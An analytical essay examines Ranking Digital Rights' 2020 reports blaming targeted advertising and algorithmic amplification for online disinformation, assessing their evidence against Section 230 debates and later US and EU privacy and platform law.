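# "It's the Business Model": Ranking Digital Rights' 2020 reports on targeted advertising and online harm

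## The two reports and the debate they entered

In 2020 Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), a research group that rates technology and telecommunications companies on their human rights policies, published two reports about disinformation and hate speech on Facebook, Google and Twitter. Nathalie Maréchal and Ellery Roberts Biddle (2020) wrote the first, *It's Not Just the Content, It's the Business Model: Democracy's Online Speech Challenge*, published on 17 March. Maréchal, Rebecca MacKinnon and Jessica Dheere wrote the second, *Getting to the Source of Infodemics: It's the Business Model*, published on 27 May. "Infodemic" is the World Health Organization's word for a glut of information, some of it false, that leaves people unable to find reliable guidance. Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the foundation of Craigslist's founder, paid for both reports.

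Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) wrote the reports for US policymakers and others interested in how governments should regulate internet platforms. RDR argued that false and hateful material spreads widely because platform companies depend on targeted advertising and the algorithms that serve it. It concluded that lawmakers should regulate how the companies amplify and target content instead of making them liable for what users post. On its page for the series, RDR summarized this as a focus on "reach rather than speech".

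MacKinnon founded RDR in 2013, after writing *Consent of the Networked*, a book on the struggle for internet freedom, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights*. She had earlier helped launch the Global Network Initiative, which set standards for how companies should answer government demands for censorship and user data. Those standards left many other human rights problems uncovered, and many of the biggest companies had not joined, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ranking Digital Rights pays tribute to departing founder Rebecca MacKinnon*. RDR responded by creating an index, for which its researchers read and score what companies publish about their policies on privacy and free expression. The first edition, in November 2015, covered 16 companies and the 2019 edition 24, by the count in the World Economic Forum's *Ranking Digital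 Rights*. The two reports make claims about both what Facebook discloses about ad targeting and how ad targeting affects the spread of a rumour, but this method can establish only the first.

In 2020 Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) was a project of the Open Technology Institute at New America, a Washington think tank. According to its announcement at the time, RDR moved on 1 January 2024 to the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on sustainable development. It became independent in April 2026, with Superbloom Design as its fiscal sponsor, according to RDR's *RDR embraces autonomy and community power* (2026). New America's web copy of the second report still carries an older notice placing RDR at the Alliance.

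### How a free service earns money

Facebook and Google charge most of their users nothing. Amnesty International, in *Surveillance Giants* (2019), described their business in three steps. First, the company builds a service that people find useful and collects extensive data about everyone who comes into contact with it, including people who never signed up. Next, its algorithms sort those people into profiles and predict their interests and behaviour. Then it sells advertisers placements aimed at people who fit a description, while keeping the data itself. At the time, advertising brought in 84% of Google's revenue and 98% of Facebook's.

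Maréchal's November 2018 essay *Targeted Advertising Is Ruining the Internet and Breaking the World* described how an ad network such as Google's DoubleClick chooses among several ads when someone opens a web page. Google knows a good deal about the visitor's friends, tastes, habits and purchasing power, and the network uses this to calculate which ad they are most likely to click and which product they are most likely to buy.

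Contextual advertising doesn't require tracking individual readers. A running shoe company buys space beside an article about marathons, and every reader of the article sees the same ad. For decades, newspapers and broadcasters relied on this kind of advertising for revenue.

Maréchal claimed that targeting gives a platform two reasons to keep people "engaged," since more time on the site yields more data and more slots for ads. Only the first reason is specific to targeting. A television channel that knows nothing about its viewers also wants them to stay through the ad break. So "the business model" covers two practices, selling attention and using personal data to sell it at a better price. A law against using personal data this way would still let platforms sell attention.

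Campaign ads make up a small part of platforms' revenue. Maréchal and colleagues cited a projection of just over $1.34 billion for US digital political advertising in the 2019–2020 election cycle, with 77% going to Facebook and Google. Twitter, which later banned political ads, earned $3 million from them in the 2018 midterms, about a thousandth of its revenue that year. Any problem with the business model therefore had to lie mostly in ordinary commercial advertising and the ranking systems built around it.

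### Section 230 and the case for liability

In Washington the debate was mostly about another law, Section 230. In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, was a publisher because it moderated its message boards, and so could be liable for what users wrote there. The ruling penalised moderation, and Congress responded the next year by passing Section 230. Brannon and Holmes (2024) describe the law's two main provisions in *Section 230*, a guide for Congress. One bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The other protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith.

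Courts have read the first provision broadly, applying it to decisions to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter a post. A group of civil rights lawyers in Chicago sued Craigslist over discriminatory housing ads its users had posted, and lost in 2008 because of this provision. The protection does not extend to material a company develops itself, federal crimes, intellectual property claims or, since 2018, certain sex trafficking cases.

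The case for narrowing Section 230 is strong, and it starts from much the same premise as RDR's argument. Platforms earn money when people look, click and share, and abuse and outrage encourage people to do all three. A harmful post can therefore be profitable for the company that carries it, while Section 230 stops the person it defames or harasses from recovering damages from that company. An economist would call this moral hazard and would expect too little moderation. Consumer Reports made a similar argument in *CR's Section 230 2020 Legislative Round-Up*, saying that without the threat of litigation, companies have more room to ignore harms that their own engagement-driven designs make worse. Companies have acted under other kinds of pressure. They took down hate speech and terrorist material when the European Commission pressed them to, and sexual images posted without consent when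 campaigners and advertisers did. The prospect of paying damages should therefore lead them to do more.

Ranking Digital Rights disagreed about the remedy. In its launch post for the first report, *Policymakers must focus on surveillance-based business models* (2020), it predicted that forcing companies to take down more content, faster, would fail and be "disastrous for free speech". A company that fears lawsuits over posts will delete whatever looks risky, including much that is lawful and true. This worry has some support. Consumer Reports judged that the 2018 sex trafficking exception seems to have worsened the harm that Congress wrote it to reduce, though this is only one law, and an unusual one.

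The liability camp has another problem besides over-removal. A false claim about a virus or a candidate often gives nobody grounds to sue, with or without Section 230, and Brannon and Holmes note that the First Amendment might block some lawsuits even after a full repeal. In 2023, the Supreme Court decided two cases about platforms that had recommended terrorist content. It found the companies not liable under the antiterrorism statute and did not rule on Section 230, according to a Congressional Research Service brief. Lower courts had until then held that Section 230 also protects recommendation algorithms, though a federal appeals court broke with that view in 2024 in a case against TikTok. On the prevailing reading, the law did not distinguish between hosting a post and promoting it, which is the distinction RDR wanted lawmakers to build on.

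Some proposals in Congress aimed to make platforms remove more content, and others to make them remove less. In June 2019 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to strip large platforms of immunity unless the Federal Trade Commission certified that they moderated without political bias. That October a House committee held a hearing on whether and how to amend Section 230. Consumer Reports counted 23 bills introduced in Congress in 2020 to change or repeal it. Among those meant to increase removal, the EARN IT Act would have lifted immunity for claims over child sexual abuse material, and the PACT Act would have lifted it for illegal content still online 24 hours after a platform received notice. The Online Freedom and Viewpoint Diversity Act, which was meant to reduce removal, would have deleted the words "otherwise objectionable" from the list of things a service may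 remove without risking liability. Consumer Reports thought this would hamper the removal of medical misinformation, spam and phishing.

Two bills introduced after the reports were published came closer to RDR's concerns. Hawley's BAD ADS Act targeted the largest platforms' immunity in order to curb behavioural advertising. The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, from Representatives Tom Malinowski and Anna Eshoo, would have exposed platforms with more than 50 million users to certain terrorism and civil rights claims if their algorithms had amplified the relevant material. Platforms that showed posts in an order users could easily understand, such as by date, would have kept their protection. Because this bill used liability to address amplification, the choice between liability and reach was not quite as clean as RDR presented it.

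The day after the second report appeared, President Trump signed an executive order seeking a narrower reading of Section 230. Later that year, Paul Barrett listed both Trump and Joe Biden among those attacking the section. Barrett's report for the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Regulating Social Media* (2020), recommended keeping the section but amending it significantly, and creating a new digital regulator. The debate has continued, with Public Knowledge reviewing bills to reform or repeal the section in *Assessing Section 230 Reform Proposals in the 119th Congress* and the Cato Institute defending it in February 2026 as "part of the solution".

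### Where the argument came from

Little in RDR's diagnosis was new in 2020. Ghosh and Scott (2018), also at New America, had already traced the problem in *Digital Deceit* to an industry built to gather attention and sell advertising, where a disinformation operator typically looks like any other customer.

Maréchal's 2018 essay for the technology site Motherboard supplied most of the causal explanation. Maréchal argued that platforms copied the old media's advertising model without the rule separating business from editorial decisions, and that their algorithms came to reward popularity over quality. In this account, newspapers lost advertising money and propagandists gained tools for sending different messages to different groups. Maréchal conceded that nobody can say how this process works in a particular instance, and compared it to climate change, which we cannot blame for a specific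 hurricane although the aggregate link is "clear and undeniable". The comparison is too strong, because climate scientists base their aggregate claim on measurements and models, while the essay relies on interviews and examples. Maréchal wrote that the advertising model needs restructuring or perhaps replacing, but asked what should replace it without proposing a remedy.

The economic theory came from Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School, whom Maréchal interviewed shortly before Zuboff published *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. In Zuboff's account, Google's investors were threatening to leave during the dotcom bust, and the company turned to logs of user behaviour that it had previously ignored. It began using them not only to improve search but also to make predictions about people's behaviour that advertisers would pay for. Zuboff called the result "surveillance capitalism",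 and RDR used the phrase in its launch post to name the underlying cause of the problem. But Zuboff also told Maréchal that surveillance capitalism is no more confined to targeted advertising than managerial capitalism was to the Model T. If she is right, a law about advertising would miss much of surveillance capitalism, which began there but has since spread.

RDR was meanwhile developing new indicators for its index. As a step towards them, it circulated a consultation draft in February 2019, *Human Rights Risk Scenarios*, on the harms that can follow from targeted advertising. It tested the indicators in a pilot study that it released alongside the first report.

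In November 2019, Amnesty International applied human rights law to the business model as a whole, whereas critics had often addressed one scandal at a time. It called the model "inherently incompatible with the right to privacy" and treated harms to free expression, freedom of thought and equality as consequences. Facebook objected that data collection does not drive its business and that it supports itself by selling advertising. Amnesty's case was easier to make than RDR's, because if mass data collection violates privacy, it does so even when it leads no one to believe a falsehood. RDR also had to show that data collection and advertising contribute to the spread of bad information, which is an empirical claim.

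These works do not independently confirm one another. Maréchal and Amnesty's Joe Westby both commented on a draft of *Special Delivery* (Singh 2020), an Open Technology Institute report on ad targeting that Newmark's foundation also supported, and Singh in turn reviewed RDR's second report. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, and staff of several advocacy groups also reviewed RDR's report, though RDR made clear that reviewing it did not mean endorsing it.

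### A cancelled launch and a change of subject

The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, six days before RDR had planned to launch the first report, *It's Not Just the Content, It's the Business Model* (2020), with a panel at New America's offices. New America's notice for the event listed Ellen Weintraub of the Federal Election Commission among the speakers and Cecilia Kang of the *New York Times* as moderator. RDR cancelled the panel but still published the report, and offered webinars instead.

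In the first report, Maréchal and Biddle focused on the coming election, with chapters on Russian interference, dishonest ads and ad targeting in the 2020 campaign. By May the obvious examples were medical, and the second report opens with false claims that 5G networks spread the virus, that garlic cures it and that Bill Gates was funding vaccines containing microchips. The pandemic had also disrupted content moderation, the usual defence against such claims. The platforms had sent their human moderators home and warned that the software replacing them would make more mistakes.

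The remedies changed much less. RDR had already said in its March launch post that the second report would call for a national privacy law and compulsory human rights impact assessments, which are structured reviews of how a company's products affect people's rights. The May report called for both and added rules on ad transparency and shareholder power. Maréchal and colleagues set antitrust aside as useful but insufficient by itself. RDR had settled on its diagnosis and main remedies before there was evidence from the pandemic, so the Covid-19 cases in the second report are best read as illustrations of a view it already held.

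## The argument: reach and targeting matter more than individual posts

RDR starts from the idea that a false post does harm mainly by reaching people. A post claiming that garlic cures Covid-19 does little harm if only a few friends see it. In November 2020 the two reports' four writers condensed them into an essay for O'Maley, Owilla and Radsch's *2020 Annual Report* (2020), a collection on the future of journalism. They wrote that nobody will ever rid the internet of extremism and disinformation, or a city of crime, without giving up free speech and due process. But they thought regulating the systems that place content and earn the companies money could "drastically reduce the power of such content".

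The case runs like this:

1. Platforms earn money from people's attention and from data about them.
2. Their content-shaping algorithms, the systems that decide what each user sees, therefore favour whatever that user will probably respond to.
3. Platforms choose which ads to show by the same logic.
4. False, hateful and discriminatory messages therefore reach the people most open to them.
5. Moderation cannot fix this. Software misjudges context and intent, so faster removal takes down lawful speech and leaves the cause in place.

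RDR had good grounds for the first three steps, which describe how the platforms work. The fourth is harder to establish, because it depends on which messages the systems favour in practice and how those messages affect the people who receive them.

### From revenue to ranking

Maréchal and Biddle divided the platforms' algorithms into two types. Content-shaping algorithms choose and order what each person sees, including ads. Moderation algorithms help human reviewers find material that breaks the rules. Politicians were mostly arguing about moderation, but RDR thought content-shaping had more effect on how much damage a post could do.

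The essay in O'Maley and colleagues' collection describes content-shaping as a loop. When someone opens their feed, the platform uses its data about them to predict which posts will hold their interest, and shows them those posts along with some ads. Whatever they do next becomes new data, which the platform uses to choose the next posts and ads. The loop also involves other people, because a platform can show a message first to the users most likely to share it, who then spread it to "thousands or even millions" more, as Ranking Digital Rights put it on its page for the series.

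Posts don't have to be false for this loop to work. Maréchal and colleagues described the systems as "designed to prioritize sensational, eye-catching, and controversial content". "Designed" seems too strong, because a company that tries to maximise responses will promote sensational posts only if people respond to them more, which makes users' tastes part of the cause. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* makes this point about social media in general, arguing that people blame either human behaviour or the algorithm for problems that come from both. One of its examples is that US politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. This doesn't excuse platforms, since they choose what their systems maximise, but it means changing how they sell ads would not solve the whole problem.

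### How a provocative ad can win cheaply

In its launch post for the first report, Ranking Digital Rights wrote that the algorithms for posts and for ads are both designed to show each user what they are most likely to engage with. For ads, the platform also has to consider how much each advertiser will pay.

Suppose a platform ranks ads by what it expects to earn from showing each one once, which is the advertiser's bid per click multiplied by the predicted chance of a click. A bank bids $10 for a dull ad about savings accounts that 1% of viewers will click, so showing it is worth 10 cents. Another advertiser bids $4 for a provocative ad that 4% will click, so showing that one is worth 16 cents. The provocative ad wins even though its buyer bid less than half as much per click, and any bid above $2.50 would have won.

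Real auctions are more complicated. A platform can also lower the scores of ads it judges to be of poor quality, and if it halved the provocative ad's score to 8 cents, the bank would win. A higher response rate raises an ad's score whether or not the ad is provocative. An ad for running shoes might get a 4% response from marathon runners just because they need shoes.

Personal data matters because it changes the platform's prediction of who will click. Suppose one person in twenty believes that phone radiation is dangerous, and an advertiser bids $4 a click to sell a protective hat. If 4% of believers and 0.1% of everyone else would click, the average response is about 0.3%. A platform that knew nothing about its users would therefore expect just over a cent from each showing, and the hat ad would lose to the bank's almost everywhere. But a platform that can pick out the believers expects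 16 cents from each showing to them, so the ad wins in the feeds of people inclined to believe the claim behind it.

### Who gets the messages

RDR's best example is a Facebook ad for a hat that would supposedly protect the wearer's head from cellphone radiation. Aaron Sankin, a journalist at The Markup, saw the ad in April 2020. Facebook told him that it targeted people interested in "pseudoscience", a category of 78 million users. Sankin then paid to promote The Markup's own posts to the same category, which confirmed that advertisers could still target it. The head of the hat company told The Markup that his team had not chosen the category, so Facebook's software had apparently selected it automatically. Facebook removed the category after Sankin told the company about it.

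This is good evidence that a platform's systems can sort people by their openness to false claims and then deliver such claims to them. Maréchal and colleagues also took it to suggest that Facebook's systems could tell which ads contained pseudoscience. That doesn't follow, because the software could have selected this ad just because people in the category tended to click on similar ones, without identifying what the hat was for. The example also doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed, although RDR thought that such an ad "reinforces the worldview" that creates demand for the product.

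RDR also worried that targeting hides a message from the people who would object to it. Everyone who reads a newspaper can see a false ad in it, and some will complain. If a platform shows the ad only to people inclined to agree with it, there may be nobody to report it or argue back.

Harm is much easier to establish with discriminatory advertising. Employers often want applicants who resemble their current staff, and Maréchal and colleagues cited ProPublica investigations showing that Facebook let advertisers target job ads by gender and exclude users by race. Someone who never sees a job ad because of their sex has lost an opportunity, whether or not anyone believes a falsehood. Brookings' *Solving the problem of racially discriminatory advertising on Facebook* reports that researchers found racial and ethnic bias in the Facebook tools that look for new users similar to an advertiser's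 existing customers, and that civil rights groups, a trade union and the US housing department all sued. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes significant changes to how the company delivers ads for housing, jobs and credit in certain markets. So targeting can do harm by itself, but this evidence concerns who sees an honest ad, and we can learn little from it about how rumours spread.

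The first report discussed Russian interference, and The Atlantic's *Russia's Election Interference Is Digital Marketing 101* explains how ad tools could serve such a campaign. The operator buys ads for several messages, sees which groups respond most to each one, and builds the rest of the social media campaign around those people. Ads that stirred up fear of Islam in America benefited from the same machine learning that helps a shop find customers. If this is right, a small advertising budget can have more influence than its size suggests, because the ads also work as market research for posts that are free to publish. This explanation of the method doesn't establish how many voters it influenced.

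Political campaigns had spent over $907 million on Facebook ads worldwide since May 2018, according to *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019), and Donald Trump's was spending more than $1 million a week. Google and Twitter had stopped advertisers from targeting people by political affiliation in late 2019, but Facebook had not. Maréchal and colleagues listed three ways a campaign could still target people there in May 2020. It could upload a list of named people from voter rolls or donor records, have Facebook find other users who resembled them, or choose from categories that Facebook had built from people's posts, likes, card purchases and friends' politics. A campaign could use any of these methods to tell different groups contradictory things. Campaigns use the same voter and donor records for direct mail and knocking on doors, as RDR acknowledged in a note, so uploading a list adds less than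 it may seem to. The other two methods depend on data and predictions that only Facebook has.

In RDR's most serious election example, Maréchal and colleagues wrote that advertisers targeted African American voters in swing states in 2016 and 2018 with ads intended to keep them from voting. Some of these ads gave false information about when, where or how to vote. Others flooded people's feeds with negative messages about the advertiser's opponent. These two kinds of ad are better considered separately. A narrow rule could forbid lying about the date of an election, and platforms had since banned such lies, though RDR doubted how well they enforced the ban. Attacking an opponent is ordinary politics, so the complaint there has to be about the targeting.

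RDR's weakest example is the protests against state lockdowns in April 2020, which it called a clear case. First Draft, an organisation that tracks disinformation, counted 100 Facebook pages that activists had set up that month for the protests. By 20 April such groups had over 900,000 members, and organisers had used the pages for at least 49 events. Reporters found well-funded organisations behind them, including the National Rifle Association, and the groups spread a lot of false information about the virus. It isn't clear what targeted advertising had to do with this, since people can find and join a group without seeing an ad for it. Maréchal and colleagues conceded that nobody outside the companies could document precisely how far ad tools had boosted Covid-19 misinformation. They pointed instead to the money and experience of the people running many of the pages. That is a reason to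 demand the companies' records, but it doesn't show that ad tools boosted the misinformation.

### Why RDR distrusted faster removal

RDR objected to deleting more posts as the answer to harmful messages because moderation software cannot understand context or intent. If a doctor posts the claim that bleach cures Covid-19 to warn patients about it, and a hoaxer posts the same claim to convince them, the two posts may share most of their words, and a crude filter will remove both or neither. Maréchal and colleagues wrote that the platforms' systems were already deleting the work of journalists and activists by mistake. They expected more of these errors if governments forced companies to remove more material across many languages and cultures, which is one reason RDR wanted Congress to leave Section 230 alone.

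The software of 2020 also missed a lot of misinformation. The Reuters Institute at Oxford examined 225 pieces of misinformation about the pandemic from the first three months of the year. Of the posts that fact-checkers had rated false, 59% of those on Twitter and 24% of those on Facebook were still up without a warning label, and 27% of those on YouTube were still up. Facebook labelled 40 million posts in March alone. RDR concluded that millions of false items remained in circulation, and a rough calculation supports this. If those 40 million were about three quarters of the false posts on Facebook, some 13 million went unlabelled.

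These figures complicate RDR's argument, though. All three companies depended on targeted advertising, yet Twitter left up false posts without a warning at more than twice Facebook's rate, even though it had banned political ads a few months earlier. The sample is small, but something other than the business model must explain a gap that wide, possibly how much effort each company made.

An experiment by Kaveh Waddell, a journalist at Consumer Reports, also supports this argument. In March 2020 Waddell invented an organisation, made a Facebook page for it and submitted ads that called the coronavirus a hoax. One advised people to stay healthy with small daily doses of bleach. Facebook approved them all, and Waddell withdrew them before they ran. Maréchal and colleagues presented this as proof of how ineffective Facebook's ad review was, and it was a bad failure. But ads are easier to moderate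 than ordinary posts, because Facebook checks them before anyone sees them and could use the money it charges for them to pay for closer review. Rejecting an ad that recommends bleach also takes little understanding of context. The experiment is therefore better evidence that Facebook did too little than that moderation cannot work.

RDR's technical claim was about the tools of 2020 and is now dated, because language models identify context and intent far better than the filters of that time. RDR's concern about free speech has held up better, because even a system that interpreted every post correctly would need someone to write a rule for which lawful posts to remove.

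Maréchal and colleagues compared the problem to oil pollution, with moderation as a downstream clean-up that will never end while the targeting and ranking systems upstream keep polluting. The comparison is useful but slightly inaccurate, because users and advertisers write the falsehoods that platforms distribute, and some would circulate even without those systems.

### What the pilot study measured

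On 16 March 2020, the day before the first report came out, RDR published the research that informed it. In *RDR Corporate Accountability Index*, Brouillette, Maréchal and colleagues (2020) tested 25 draft indicators on eight companies. Five were American (Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter) and three were European telecommunications companies (Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica and Vodafone). The indicators set standards for what a company should publish, such as its rules on ad targeting or how its algorithms curate content. As it does for its index, RDR judged the companies only on their public policies, and a second researcher checked the first researcher's judgements. The team then resolved any differences and invited each company to comment. RDR gave no scores because the indicators were drafts, and it didn't apply every indicator to every company.

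None of the eight companies disclosed whether it assessed the risks that its targeted advertising posed to free expression, privacy or non-discrimination. Microsoft was the only American company to disclose that it assessed the impact of its algorithms. Telefónica and Vodafone publicly committed to respecting human rights when developing and using algorithms, but none of the American companies did.

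*RDR pilot study underscores the need for rights-based standards in targeted advertising* reported that no company disclosed how it developed and trained its algorithmic systems. The companies also didn't disclose whether or how users could control the use of their information or the categories they fell into. Most published some rules on ad targeting, but none published data on what users could do to get an ad removed for breaking them. Maréchal and colleagues added in May that Google, Facebook and Twitter left the enforcement of their ad policies out of their transparency reports.

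This is solid evidence of secrecy, and anyone could check it by reading the same policies. It is weaker evidence of poor oversight, since a company may assess risks without saying so publicly. The contrast between Europe and America also needs some care, because it is unsurprising that some of the European telecommunications companies did better. Brouillette and colleagues included telecommunications companies partly because earlier research had found European ones among the few that assessed the risks of their algorithms.

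Like the index, the study can't show whether targeted advertising spreads disinformation. Brouillette and colleagues wrote in their introduction that hate speech and disinformation "stem from" a business model built on personal data, but they cited Zuboff's book for this and offered it as a reason for doing the study. Their choice of companies also gives this claim little support, since Apple and Microsoft make most of their money from devices and software and were just as silent about the risks of targeted advertising as Facebook was.

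RDR sometimes acknowledged how little it could see. Its summary of the pilot study describes how algorithms build profiles of users and offer them to advertisers, then adds, "At least we think that's what algorithms do". In the launch post, RDR said that companies could significantly reduce disinformation and hateful content by changing their systems. That claim is in tension with another in the same post, that only the companies knew enough to work out which changes to make. The companies' secrecy is a good argument for compulsory disclosure, but it also prevented RDR from knowing how much a change would achieve.

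### From "not just the content" to "root cause"

The first report's title says that the problem is "not just" the content, so the content may matter too. In their abstract, Maréchal and Biddle wrote that the platforms' algorithms "can cause or catalyze social harm". This is a modest claim, and the pseudoscience category and the job ads are enough to support it.

Ten weeks later Maréchal and colleagues called targeted advertising and the algorithms behind it "the root cause" of the companies' failure to stop the flow of misinformation. RDR had already written of an "underlying cause" in its March launch post, so the phrase is weak evidence that the pandemic hardened its position. RDR's claims differ in strength mostly because the abstract is worded more cautiously than the other texts.

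Read literally, the sentence about the root cause covers only why the companies failed to stop misinformation, not why misinformation exists or why people believe it. Maréchal and colleagues acknowledged that platforms belong to a wider system that includes news organisations, political leaders and celebrities. One of the false posts they discussed, about a supposed cure for Covid-19, came from Rudy Giuliani, the president's lawyer, who had other ways to reach the public. But they also called the business model "the real source of the problem", and wrote that false information about the virus would be "much less effective" without algorithmic targeting and amplification.

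That last claim is a prediction about what would happen if the targeting and amplification stopped, and RDR ran no experiment that could test it. It also combines the two, although a platform could change one and keep the other. Calling targeted advertising the root cause would require evidence that much less false material spreads when a platform changes its advertising but not its ranking.

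## What the reports asked for, who took it up and what became law

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) addressed the first report's demands mainly to the companies and the second's mainly to Congress. Its March 2020 launch post described disclosure as a first step. Once regulators and the public understood the platforms' systems, they could debate "whether to regulate the algorithms themselves, and if so, how". But even before that debate, RDR proposed a privacy law that would cut off much of the data the algorithms use.

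### What the companies could do themselves

New America's summary of the first report lists eight demands, most of them about companies' rules for posts and ads. Companies should publish these rules, enforce them fairly, let people appeal restrictions on their speech, and report regularly on the results. These measures would help people whose posts a company removes by mistake and let outsiders check whether the company enforces its own ad policies, but they would not reduce the reach of a false post.

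RDR's remaining demands were that companies explain the purpose of their content-shaping algorithms and the variables that influence them, disclose how advertisers can target people, and let users decide whether and how algorithms shape what they see. Of these, only user control would stop a person's behaviour from determining which posts they see next, and only for people who change the setting.

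In Ranking Digital Rights' *To stem misinformation online, Congress must address targeted advertising*, Maréchal and colleagues wrote that Congress had run out of time to act before the November 2020 election, so they asked Facebook, Google and Twitter to curtail political ad targeting voluntarily. They suggested three options: limit targeting to the categories that print and broadcast advertisers use, such as geographic area; stop advertisers from targeting individuals until after the election; or run only contextual ads for the three months before it. Maréchal and colleagues wrote that such measures would "dramatically reduce" election disinformation, but they did not estimate how much of it depended on ad targeting.

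Facebook instead refused new political ads in the last week of the campaign and paused political ads after the polls closed. Campaigns could still target the ads they were already running.

Companies disclosed somewhat more about ranking. In September 2021 Facebook published guidelines on the types of post it demotes in its feed. New America's *Facebook Releases Information on Algorithmic Content Ranking, but More Transparency Is Needed* (2021) called this the first comprehensive set of ranking policies from any internet platform. But Facebook still didn't adequately explain how its feed worked, or show whether demoting harmful posts had reduced their distribution.

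That December, Ranking Digital Rights helped extend the Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary standard for openness about content moderation, to cover paid content and targeted advertising. Facebook, Google and Twitter had endorsed the original version, but an Open Technology Institute evaluation that Maréchal and colleagues cited found that all three fell far short of it. A company's endorsement of the new version would therefore have been weak evidence that it would comply.

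The European Union made several of these demands law in its Digital Services Act of 2022. The Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems, give reasons when they restrict a post and let users complain. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't use profiling. Users have to choose that version, so engagement-based ranking can remain the default. The European Commission has since begun to challenge the defaults. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act, citing its highly personalised recommendations and features such as infinite scroll.

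### A privacy law to weaken the predictions

Maréchal and colleagues thought a federal privacy law was perhaps Congress's strongest tool against misinformation. Without detailed personal data, an ad like the one for the radiation-proof hat would usually lose its auction. RDR expected a similar effect on posts. It also liked that regulating data doesn't restrict what people may say, and so avoids most of the First Amendment problems that regulating content would raise.

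The law would require data minimisation and purpose limitation. A company could collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose and use it only for that purpose. Maréchal and colleagues defined the purpose from the user's point of view. People join a social network to keep in touch with others, and advertising is just how the company pays for it. Facebook could keep a list of a user's friends, but it couldn't buy records of the user's card purchases to help advertisers. Advertising would count as the purpose only if the company clearly described it that way to the public.

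This definition works better for ads than for feeds. YouTube could argue that personal recommendations are part of the service people come for, and many users would agree. It could then keep using their viewing history to rank videos. A platform can also promote a post because a million people have shared it, without knowing anything about the person who sees it. RDR's law would therefore limit targeting more reliably than amplification, although RDR expected it to limit both.

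The proposed ad rules would have barred advertisers from uploading lists of named people, and from using any audience category without users' active consent. Platforms could have targeted ads only on information that users had volunteered on the platform itself, such as their language, broad region or favourite sports team. Facebook's "pseudoscience" category would have been illegal, because Facebook inferred which users were interested in pseudoscience. RDR did not ask for a total ban in 2020. Maréchal and colleagues noted that a growing number of commentators wanted one, and said that companies should at least have to prove that their business model could be compatible with human rights.

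RDR argued that user consent should not permit discriminatory ads or the collection of data needed to target them. Maréchal and colleagues thought consent was meaningless when companies didn't clearly disclose what they did with people's data. They also argued that targeting can violate the rights of whole groups, which is a better reason for this rule. If an employer shows a job ad only to men who have agreed to targeting by sex, the harm falls on women, who never see the ad and were never asked to consent.

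RDR's test depended on both the ad and the audience category. A shop could advertise dresses to women who had agreed to it, but an employer couldn't use the same category to hide a vacancy from men. The test misses cases where the employer chose no category but the platform's software still shows the job ad mostly to men because it predicts that they will click.

RDR also wanted a well-funded agency to enforce the law and a right for individuals to sue. It had seen Europe struggle to enforce its General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. Two years later, regulators had fined only one major technology company under it, Google, and the €50 million fine was about a tenth of the company's daily sales.

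Congress has not passed a comprehensive privacy law. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, which included a data minimisation duty, came closest. A House committee approved it 53 to 2, but it never reached a vote in the full House. Another attempt failed in 2024. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, quotes a privacy lawyer who blames some of these failures on lawmakers from California and other states who didn't want a federal law to override their states' laws.

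As written, the SECURE Data Act, the main bill of 2026, meets some of RDR's demands. John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced it on 21 April, and the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce it, according to PPC Land's *House Republicans unveil SECURE Data Act to replace US state privacy laws*. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* reports that companies would have to minimise the data they collect and get consent before using sensitive information.

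But RDR wanted targeted advertising to be off unless users turned it on, and this bill would leave it on unless they opted out. The opt-out also largely wouldn't apply to pseudonymised data, which nobody can reasonably link to an identified person, according to Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *The SECURE Data Act*, an advertising industry analysis. Ad systems often recognise people by a device or account number, so this exception could cover a lot of ordinary targeting. MediaPost's *House Republicans Introduce Industry-Friendly Privacy Bill* likewise concluded that businesses wouldn't have to let people refuse common forms of targeted advertising. IAPP's *US Republicans introduce latest comprehensive privacy legislation* reported that the draft also gave individuals no right to sue and required no data protection impact assessments.

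Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told a House subcommittee that the bill would not require "real data minimization". In *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (2026), she argued that rights to opt out or delete data leave individuals to protect themselves, and that the law should put that duty on companies instead. RDR made much the same criticism of consent in 2020.

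By September 2026, an expert Quinlan interviewed thought the chance of any comprehensive privacy law that year was "vanishingly small". The House did pass a bill on children's online privacy and safety, but key senators opposed it, according to Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*. Meanwhile, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama have enacted privacy laws that take effect in 2027, and several other states have tightened theirs, adding limits on things like precise location and inferences about sensitive traits. The SECURE Data Act would override the laws of at least 20 states, so passing it could leave some Americans with less protection than they have now.

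Europe has moved closer to RDR's position. In May 2018 the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained that Facebook forced people to accept targeted ads to use a social network. Maréchal and colleagues cited the complaint while it was still pending. In January 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €390 million, after the EU's data protection board found that Meta couldn't justify behavioural ads as a necessary part of its contract with users. That finding is very close to RDR's view of what a service is for. Meta later offered Europeans a choice between paying a subscription and accepting targeted ads. In April 2025 the Commission fined it €200 million over that choice, under a separate law on large platforms. Regulators and Meta were still arguing about how to comply seven years after the complaint, although the rule was clear enough.

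The Digital Services Act also bans online platforms from using profiling to show ads to people they know to be minors, and from using sensitive data such as health, religion or political opinions to profile anyone for ads. Other profiling remains legal if the company complies with data protection law.

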